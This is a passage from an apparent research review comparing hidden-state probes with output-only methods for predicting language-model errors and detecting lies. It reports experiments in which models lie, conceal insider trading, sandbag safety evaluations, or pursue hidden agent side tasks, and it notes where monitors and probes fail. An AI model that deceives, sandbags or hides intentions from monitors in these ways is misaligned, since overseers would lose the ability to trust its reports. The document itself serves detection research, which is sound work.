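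Another test shows that on the factual datasets and MATH, the probes respond mostly to the names and nouns in a question. The researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, introduced by a phrase such as "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for this text. On the factual datasets, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On MATH they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On GSM1K, which consists of everyday word problems, they did no better than guessing.

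### Predictors that also read the answer

A detector that runs after the model has answered has more information to use. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made the cross-model comparison with whole models instead of probes. They fine-tuned one model to predict whether another would answer a question correctly, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. A model trained to predict its own errors could use everything in its own weights.

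In one comparison, the predictors saw only questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The AUROCs were:

| Model making the prediction | Errors of Qwen2.5-7B | Errors of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.728 |

Llama predicted both models' errors better than Qwen did. Averaged over the two columns, a model predicted its own errors 0.009 better than the other model did. Ashuach and colleagues got a similar result on full test sets with a different training method.

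When the predictors also received the answers, the stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted Llama 3 70B's errors better than Llama itself did. Qwen scores higher on MMLU, 83.5% against 78.3%, so it more often has the information needed to check Llama's answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 marked answers from each of eight models. The resulting "generalized correctness model" reads the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. The table compares it with the answering model's own P(True) and with a version of Qwen3-8B trained on that model's answers alone:

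| Model that answers | Its own P(True), untrained | Predictor trained on this model | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were not among the eight models, so the general predictor was not trained on their answers. It still did at least as well as the predictors that were. In a version given only the chosen multiple-choice option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of what the predictor learned therefore applies to models in general.

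The large gains over P(True) come partly from training on labels, which P(True) doesn't use. The study also doesn't compare the general predictor with a probe on the answering model's hidden states, so it doesn't show whether such a probe would add anything. It does show that an outsider with graded answers and an 8-billion-parameter model can build an output-only detector far stronger than the untrained ones in most benchmarks.

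### Recall and truth

For factual questions, the private signal may indicate that a model has recalled something, but not that it is true. Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly represent this recall. Errors with no stored association form distinct clusters in the hidden states, while errors based on a misleading association largely overlap with correct answers and are harder for a probe to detect.

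This account fits the layers in which Ashuach and colleagues found the factual gap, and the absence of a gap in mathematics. It also implies a limit to how much access to weights can help. A probe on A might reveal that A has nothing stored about an obscure person, even if B has stored a lot about them. The probe would be less useful when A has stored a misleading association. Models trained on similar text may share that association and make the same error, and the question would then not appear among the disagreements. Neither study tests this directly.

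### Knowledge that a model does not express

The strongest evidence that hidden states contain more than a model's output comes from a different kind of experiment. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's internals rank possible answers to a question better than its token probabilities do. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

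*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

This measure resembles AUROC but is calculated separately for each question. The researchers used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers.

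They compared a linear probe with three output-only scores: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). The probe read the hidden state for the question and a proposed answer. Its training set contained 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with the right answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. The probe therefore learned to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, not to recognize hard questions for the model.

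One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B scored the answers as follows:

| Answer | Correct | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
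| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probe ranks all of them correctly, while P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe's *K* of 1 is 60% higher than P(True)'s 0.625, and the paper reports its gaps this way, as a percentage of the output-only score's *K*. Over all questions, the probe's average *K* was higher than that of the best output-only score by 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. P(True) was the best output-only score in every case, and it did well on Llama, which accounts for much of the smaller gap there.

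On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. No method based on sampling consistency could have found those answers. But using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples improved accuracy only modestly. Averaged over the three smaller models, accuracy was 23.7% when choosing the answer with the highest probe score, compared with 22.3% when choosing the one with the highest probability.

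The probe had labelled training data and the output-only scores did not, so the 40% gap doesn't isolate the value of hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training facts separate from those in the test, so overlap between them doesn't explain the probe's advantage. Classifiers trained on the words of the questions and answers, or on the model's initial representations of those words, scored about 50% in a balanced test, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 64%. The study did not train an output-only detector on the model's token probabilities or on its answers to follow-up questions, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

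These results are compatible with the small gaps in *Masked by Consensus* because the two studies measure different things. Ashuach and colleagues ask which questions a model will get wrong, and difficulty shared across models predicts this well. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Inside-Out* also uses a different baseline. It compares a model's hidden states with the same model's token probabilities and involves no other model. The probe may have ranked "Volvo Buses" first because Gemma stores a fact that it fails to express, but another model that knows the B58 is a bus could also pick out the right answer. A model can therefore fail to express knowledge that other models also have. The extent of hidden knowledge is itself disputed, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model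 Says?* (2026) answers its title question with "Mostly Not".

A direct test would combine the two designs by training probes on several models to rank the answers that one of those models proposed, then checking whether that model's own hidden states still rank them best. If they did, particularly on facts that the other models don't know, access to that model's weights would give a clear advantage over anything an outsider could build.

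## Tests on tasks the detector was not trained for

In most of the tests so far where white-box detectors did better, the questions were similar to the probe's training data. Sampling consistency and token probabilities need no training, so they can't overfit to one task, although their accuracy still varies between tasks. A supervised probe may learn a signal that predicts errors only in its training data. Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset and got AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. In *PARALLAX*, most of the probes tested on a new dataset scored close to chance. A company whose users can ask about anything will have to use its detector on some tasks for which it has no labelled answers.

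### Reading the exact answer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between ten datasets, using four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first built a better probe. Many probes read the last token of the whole reply, but this one reads the last token of the exact answer. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Connecticut and answers "Hartford", then describes the city, the probe reads the last token of "Hartford".

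The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct when training and test questions come from the same dataset. The output-only column gives the best of 14 scores, which include two versions of P(True) and statistics of token probabilities and logits (the raw values that a model converts into probabilities).

| Dataset | Best output-only | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
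| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Movies (who played a role) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Winobias (pronouns and gender stereotypes) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| WinoGrande | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| NLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Math | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

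The last-token probe trails the best output-only score on five of the ten datasets, while the exact-answer probe leads on all ten. Exceptions occur on other models, such as Mistral-7B without instruction tuning, where the lowest token probability in the exact answer reached 0.85 on TriviaQA, against 0.84 for the probe. The study did not include sampling methods or judges.

Part of the probe's lead may come from how the researchers located the exact answer in each reply. On open-ended questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer and, if it was missing, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the answer. Right and wrong answers therefore mostly went through different procedures, and the probe could have learned to detect which procedure was used. A deployed detector has no reference answer, so it would need a model to extract every answer. In a small check, this extraction worked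 for 95% to 99% of replies.

### Transfer between skills

Orgad and colleagues then tested probes on datasets the probes had not been trained on. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the lowest logit in the exact answer, which needs no training, did about as well. The transferred probes rarely beat it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the other three models showed similar patterns. The AUROCs above 0.5 are therefore not clear evidence of a general signal for truth.

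This happened even though the design favoured the probes in two ways. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and they scored transfer as:

transfer score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as 0.7, as it would under the scoring rule that Li and colleagues use.

Probes did transfer within some groups of tasks that need similar skills, such as factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and common-sense reasoning (Winobias, WinoGrande and NLI). The evidence for the second group is weaker because the logit baseline scored only 0.48 to 0.54 on those datasets, and the transfer score can't fall below 0.5.

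One possible explanation is that the part of a probe's signal that transfers to new tasks mostly reflects the model's confidence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the raw probe signal across 14 models. Token probabilities provide this confidence signal without training a detector.

Good results on the training task don't show which probes will transfer. Chauhan trained a probe on each of four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and all scored 0.70 to 0.74 on TriviaQA. On SelfAware, a dataset with many unanswerable questions, the probes at layers 8 and 24 did slightly better than chance, and those at layers 16 and 32 failed.

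Training on the same kind of task does not guarantee success on a new dataset either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, using the hidden states of four models as they read answers they had not written. On HaluEval, the probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summarization. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the dialogue scores. It does contain summaries, yet AUROC on summaries was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. Differences in wording between HaluEval's right and wrong answers may partly explain the high scores for question answering.

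### Separate directions for separate tasks

If each task has its own signal for correctness, probes would be expected to transfer poorly. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for these signals with a method close to the difference of means. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they take the hidden state for the right answer and subtract the average hidden state for the wrong ones. The average of these differences is a direction *d*, and a new answer's score is:

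score = *d*·*h* / |*d*|

where *h* is the answer's hidden state, scaled to length 1. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be right.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693 on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the average log-probability of the answer. Both detectors scored answer options from the dataset, not answers the model had written.

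The researchers also compared directions from ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA. They measured similarity with the cosine of the angle θ between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine affects transfer because a direction from one task separates the right and wrong answers of another by, on average:

separation = |*d*₂| cos θ

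where *d*₂ is the second task's own direction. With a cosine of 0.16, only 16% of the separation remains. All the cosines for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B were between −0.16 and 0.16, and the highest for any of the five models was 0.31.

These figures probably understate the similarity, because 50 questions give only a rough estimate of a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The reported variation between questions implies that two estimates of the ARC direction for Llama-3.2-1B, made from separate sets of 50 questions, would have a cosine of only about 0.4. The estimate of the biology direction is probably even noisier, since MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 calibration questions per subject.

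Transfer was better than the cosines suggest. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose when the ARC direction was used to choose between answer options, instead of the highest average log-probability.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
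| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

On Qwen, the ARC direction helped almost as much with biology as with ARC, although the ARC and biology directions were nearly at right angles. It helped less on TruthfulQA, where a direction from TruthfulQA's questions added 38 to 45 points. It made sentence completion worse. These results are broadly consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on the skill involved.

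The ARC direction didn't help with freely generated answers. The researchers had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute this to the format, since the generated answers were longer than the calibration answers. But the questions also came from a different dataset, so the test can't separate the effect of format from the effect of dataset.

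Armstrong and colleagues have since reversed their main conclusion and retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The revised abstract compares the direction with the model's lettered output (its choice among lettered options). The direction scored below the best lettered output in all 36 comparisons, with TruthfulQA as the exception, and a gap remained even with 200 calibration questions.

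The abstract gives no reason for the change, but the stronger baseline probably explains much of it. In the first version, the model scored each answer without seeing the other options, and Llama-3.1-8B got only 46% of ARC-Challenge questions right. When it chooses a letter instead, the model can compare the options. With a better prompt, much of what looked like hidden knowledge would probably have shown up in the output.

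### Plausible false statements

Probes can also fail when the false statements become more realistic. The SAPLMA study made most of its false statements by filling templates with random wrong values, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated that study and then made the test harder in two steps.

In the first step, the researchers kept the templates but chose more plausible errors. For each true statement, they used the model to calculate the perplexity of every alternative, then sampled a false version from those with a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true statement. They also dropped facts the model seemed not to know.

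The second step used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that the model being tested got right about half the time. The table gives accuracy at the best of five layers, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Llama 2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
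| Random errors | Random errors | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random errors | Plausible errors | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Plausible errors | Plausible errors | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Own answers | Own answers | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Training on plausible errors helped little, so most of the first drop comes from harder statements, not from a mismatch between training and test data. The probes in the last row did only slightly better than guessing even though they were trained on the model's own answers to questions from other quiz websites, so their low score isn't mainly a failure to transfer either.

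The questions make this last test unusually hard. Each has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't succeed by recognizing difficult questions. Some of the errors may also come from misleading associations, and Cheang and colleagues found that these produce hidden states much like those of correct answers.

A smaller test, which reran part of the original study, shows that a probe can remain partly useful on a new kind of text even when the best threshold and layer change. Probes trained on the template statements scored 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, and reached an AUROC of 0.77 at the last layer. Asking the model to label the sentences, with three or five examples in the prompt, gave only 0.48. But the probe's accuracy was 0.64 at the usual threshold of 0.5, and rose to 0.73 only after the researchers reset the threshold to about 0.89. The last layer had also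 been the least accurate of the five on template statements, so choosing a layer from those results would have led to a worse one for the generated sentences.

### Attempts to improve transfer

Semantic entropy probes partly avoid this problem because a developer can retrain them for a new task without labelled answers. However, they may be less accurate than semantic entropy, the method they imitate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that semantic entropy was the strongest single method on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, ahead of a semantic entropy probe.

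Reading more layers may also help. On familiar tasks, the average AUROC of the cross-layer probe CLAP was at most 0.02 higher than that of the best last-layer probe. Suresh and colleagues report larger gains over single-layer probes on questions from new domains, where CLAP also beat semantic entropy probes. The larger gains would make sense if the most useful layer changes with the task, as it did for OPT-6.7B. Both comparisons are between white-box detectors, so they don't show whether CLAP still outperforms output-only detectors.

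Another option is to restrict what the probe can learn, which *Grounding Probes* did by tuning the penalty on large weights or compressing the hidden states to 512 numbers. Compression reduced the difference between training and test AUROC from 0.09–0.20 to about 0.01, and tuning the penalty achieved most of that reduction. These restrictions prevent a probe from memorizing its training examples, but they would not remove a real signal that is specific to one task. The lookback detector's attention ratios also transferred better than hidden states did, possibly because the ratios have a similar meaning in summarization and question answering.

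Orgad and colleagues suggest training on more diverse data but don't test it. Their results and those of Armstrong and colleagues don't rule out that it could work. If two tasks have directions *d*₁ and *d*₂ at right angles, a probe that uses *d*₁ + *d*₂ can separate right from wrong answers on both, though each direction adds noise to the other task. Mixed training would be harder if the directions were opposed, and it may not help on tasks outside the mix.

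### How many labels a probe needs

The number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on which output-only detector it has to beat. In the first version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a probe trained on 50 questions, each with one right and usually three wrong answers, beat the log-probability of an answer. Training on 100 questions didn't improve accuracy on either of the two models in that comparison. Two hundred questions weren't enough to beat lettered output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) also got good results from a few dozen labels, but its linear models estimated economic statistics and did not detect errors.

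A probe trained on a small dataset can also perform much worse than a competing method. In experiments by Li and colleagues, SAPLMA did worse than perplexity in the small runs but better in the main results.

A white-box detector can be less accurate than a black-box one even when it is trained on thousands of labelled answers. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on about 5,200 labelled TriviaQA answers from each of six models. For five of the models, classifiers that read hidden states were more accurate than the model's stated confidence, by 2 to 10 percentage points. For the sixth, Llama 3 8B, stated confidence was correct 79% of the time and the hidden-state classifier 76%.

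These results don't show how many labels a probe needs to outperform a sampling method. Finding out would require training the probe on progressively more labels and testing it on the same questions each time. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers from the target task can run a smaller version of this experiment by training the probe on some of them and using the rest to compare it with output-only detectors.

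## Controlled experiments on lying

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believed as well as what is true. They therefore prompt or train models to lie in known ways and check whether the detector flags the lies. Results differ on whether probes beat judges, and much of the difference comes from what the judges could read in each study.

### Evidence for a belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if at least one of three kinds of evidence supports it:

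| Evidence | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The context states the fact | A tool returns one result and the model reports another | The model may have overlooked the result |
| The model answers differently when nothing pushes it to lie | It picks C in ten out of ten attempts, then argues for D after a hint that D is correct | The pressure may change the belief as well as the answer |
| Training required the model to learn the fact | Developers train it to treat every user as a woman | The model may learn the behaviour as a reflex |

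Labels based on the context or on well-known facts hold for any competent model, so researchers can collect the text once and reuse it. Labels based on a model's other beliefs apply only to that model, so researchers have to establish those beliefs again for each new model.

To check that a prompted answer is a lie, researchers usually ask the model the same question under a neutral prompt. Cooney and colleagues built a test set called Varied Deception from trivia questions. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again with a prompt that encourages honesty and with one that encourages lying. A role-play prompt might still lead the model to sincerely believe the false answer, in which case the answer would not be a lie.

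Beliefs from training are harder to verify. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may now believe it, or may produce the sentence without any sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms, models that researchers train to have a known flaw. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three of the families, the developers had tested only the models' behaviour.

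Another reason for doubt is that many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Even without training to instil hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, it produced confessions to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

A stronger check is whether the model uses the belief when nobody asks about it, as in the French translation described at the start. On new questions of this kind, an earlier organism trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. The organisms Cooney and colleagues trained for the same test made the intended assumption 60% of the time with Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% with Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because the questions can be answered without it.

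This method is partly circular because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already detected.

### Lies that the transcript gives away

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), introduced the best-known deception probes. The team tried two simple training sets. One pairs factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other contains role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the first set with each statement cut off five words before its end, often before the words that make it true or false. The probe therefore learns mostly how an instruction to deceive changes the hidden states.

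The tests used replies written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including some in which it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The threshold correction described at the start lowers at least one of these recall figures considerably.

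According to Apollo Research's summary of the same work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes when it read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The researchers had spent more effort refining the probes than they had on the judge's prompt. Access to Llama's internals added little in these tests, probably because the lies were obvious from the text, as in the insider-trading example. Apollo Research called for tests in which the deception is not obvious from the transcript.

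The 1% false positive rate also applies only to ordinary chat. The probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to honest replies in the deception scenarios, so it may partly detect text about deception. It also flagged some honest confessions of earlier lies. A reviewer who uses it on suspicious conversations should expect a false positive rate above 1%.

Probes may have a clearer advantage when a judge can't easily check the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues write that, in a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues, probes detected "strategic dishonesty", in which models lie in response to unsafe requests, at least as well as black-box monitors did. A judge that sees only the text may need to know the correct answer to a dangerous technical question to catch such a lie.

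The labels in Liars' Bench have the same difficulty. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check the original questions about hazardous knowledge. It found a wrong answer key for 20% of them, several correct or ambiguous answers for 8%, and no correct answer for 2%. The researchers' spot checks suggested a similar error rate.

Liars' Bench covers both prompted and trained lies, and its results are much worse than Apollo Research's. Cooney and colleagues report that Liars' Bench found balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings, for both Apollo-style probes and classifiers that use the model's answers to unrelated questions. Some of these failures may be due to mislabelled lies or to models that never held the hidden belief. The detectors could also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a threshold that did not carry over to new data.

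### Judges that read the model's reasoning

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on Varied Deception, using models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the question, the reply and any written reasoning, but not the system prompt that encouraged honesty or lying. Two were probes, the rebuilt Apollo probe and one that reads the hidden state where the model answers "did you lie?". The fourth was an output-only classifier based on patterns in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply.

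The table shows balanced accuracy for a selection of the models:

| Model | Judge | Apollo-style probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
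| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The judge had the highest score on 27 of the 32 models and tied for first on another. It came last on the four models at the bottom of the table, which have no built-in reasoning mode. On these, the judge was given only a question and a false answer, so it had little to distinguish a lie from an ordinary error. Cooney and colleagues describe removing the system prompt only for the judge, so the hidden states used by the probes probably still reflected the instruction to lie.

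The judge's threshold may also have contributed to its low scores. The judge counted a reply as a lie only if it rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, a cut-off the researchers chose without tuning.

The unrelated-questions classifier, which needs no internal access, tied with the better probe on two of these four models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, and beat it on a third, Gemma 3 12B. The fourth, Gemma 3 27B, was the only one of the 32 models on which a probe beat both output-only detectors.

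A variant of this classifier comes closer to isolating the effect of access. The researchers kept the 50 questions and the training labels but replaced the probabilities with hidden states from the answers. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76 over 20 models, and it was lower on 17 of them. The variant also used a different type of classifier and only one layer, so a better design might have avoided the drop in accuracy.

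All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. For the judge, part of this trend probably comes from the models without reasoning, which are near the bottom of the index.

### Lies that come from training

When a model is prompted to lie, the instruction to lie stays in its context. To test lies without such an instruction, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms of seven kinds, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections to them. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the questions and corrected responses. The organisms include the one that hides its belief about the user's gender, one that invents citations,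 and one that underperforms at mathematics in English. Each acts on its secret, mentions it in its reasoning, and denies it to the user.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with reasoning | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

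The judge's figures for prompted lies are its scores on the two base models, and the others are medians.

The test favours the judge, which read the organisms' reasoning, because the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the secret, to confirm that the organisms held their beliefs. A model that lied without writing down its intentions would have failed this check, and a judge would have found it much harder to catch. The 0.82 is therefore evidence for monitoring written reasoning when it reveals the model's intentions, not for reading replies alone.

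The probes failed for different reasons. The researchers also gave the unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the original system prompt about the user's gender, so that it told the same lie because of an instruction. On this prompted version, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained version. The Apollo-style probe scored 0.50 even on the prompted version, so it had apparently not learned a signal that covers this sort of denial.

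### A larger training set

The Apollo-style probe is trained on one narrow type of text. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team called for experiments with much larger and more diverse datasets. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, released one, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. Almost every label can be determined from the context or common knowledge. Based on a sample checked by Claude Fable 5, the researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

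In about three quarters of the transcripts, the last question is about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The earlier answer and the final reply may each be honest or deceptive. The transcript is labelled by the final reply, so admitting an earlier lie counts as honest, and denying that an earlier truthful answer was true counts as a falsehood. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting deception anywhere in the conversation, which Apollo Research's probe may have been doing when it flagged honest confessions.

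The probes train almost entirely on text that the probed model did not write. Most of the probed models produced none of the training transcripts, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning. The tests on a model's own lies are therefore out-of-distribution in several ways.

The study compares four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers. The sizes below are for Qwen3.5-397B, and the AUROCs are for held-out FIBS transcripts:

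| Probe | How it works | Adjustable weights | AUROC on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages a linear probe from each layer, last token only | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Averages a small neural network from each layer, last token only | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | Combines the layers, then uses the average over tokens and how features vary together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | A small transformer that compares tokens, then layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

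The last two read every token of the final question and reply. For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the average of the single-layer probes.

To score a transcript, the researchers usually add a question and fill in the model's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then subtract one probe score from the other:

contrast = score(answer that would be a lie) − score(answer that would be true)

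Here, "would be a lie" means a lie if the model had misbehaved. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores, such as a suspicious topic. It applies the team's earlier idea of inserting an answer and checking whether it registers as a lie.

The natural output-only rival is the model's own preference between the two answers, which the study calls its self-report:

self-report = ln P(answer that admits the lie) − ln P(answer that denies it)

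This needs token probabilities but not weights.

More training data helped, though with diminishing returns. The researchers trained each probe on 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts and tested it on agent transcripts from three large models. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised AUROC in all twelve combinations of probe and model, and the gain was statistically clear in nine. Ten of the gains were 0.010 or less. The largest, 0.175, was for the MLPEnsemble probe on Kimi K3.

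The variety of sources mattered less than expected. With 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of sources from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, a single source was clearly worse than several for most of the probes. Fourteen sources may already have provided most of the variety that helps on these tests.

### Monitoring agents

The agent tests use two existing benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An agent does an ordinary task with software tools. In some runs, its system prompt also tells it to pursue a second task that the user didn't request and to hide it from the user. Claude Haiku 5.5 marks the first step that serves the hidden task. That step and all later ones count as positives, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negatives. After every step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user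 did not ask you to do?" and probe the answer.

The strongest probe narrowly beat the strongest judge on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 against 0.976 on BashArena. The judges are "action-only", meaning they read the agent's messages and tool calls but not its reasoning.

The difference is much larger at a low false positive rate. The next table gives AUROC on BashArena, followed by recall when each detector flags at most 1% of the negative steps:

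| Agent | Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | Agent as its own judge | EFC probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976, 35% | 0.957, 42% | 0.980, 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967, 51% | 0.866, 0% | 0.972, 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967, 48% | 0.978, 76% | 0.991, 92% |

The thresholds for both judges and probes came from the test data. The 0% arises because Nemotron gave the maximum suspicion score to slightly more than 1% of the negative steps, which left no usable threshold. A judge that gives whole-number scores is at a disadvantage here because many steps tie for the top score.

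On SHADE-Arena, whether a probe or a black-box judge did better depended on the agent and the threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe caught 73% of positive steps at a 1% false positive rate, at least 25 percentage points more than Kimi K3 as a judge. With Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% and the best probe caught 64.5%. At a 5% false positive rate, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 89% of Nemotron's positive steps and the best probe caught 79%.

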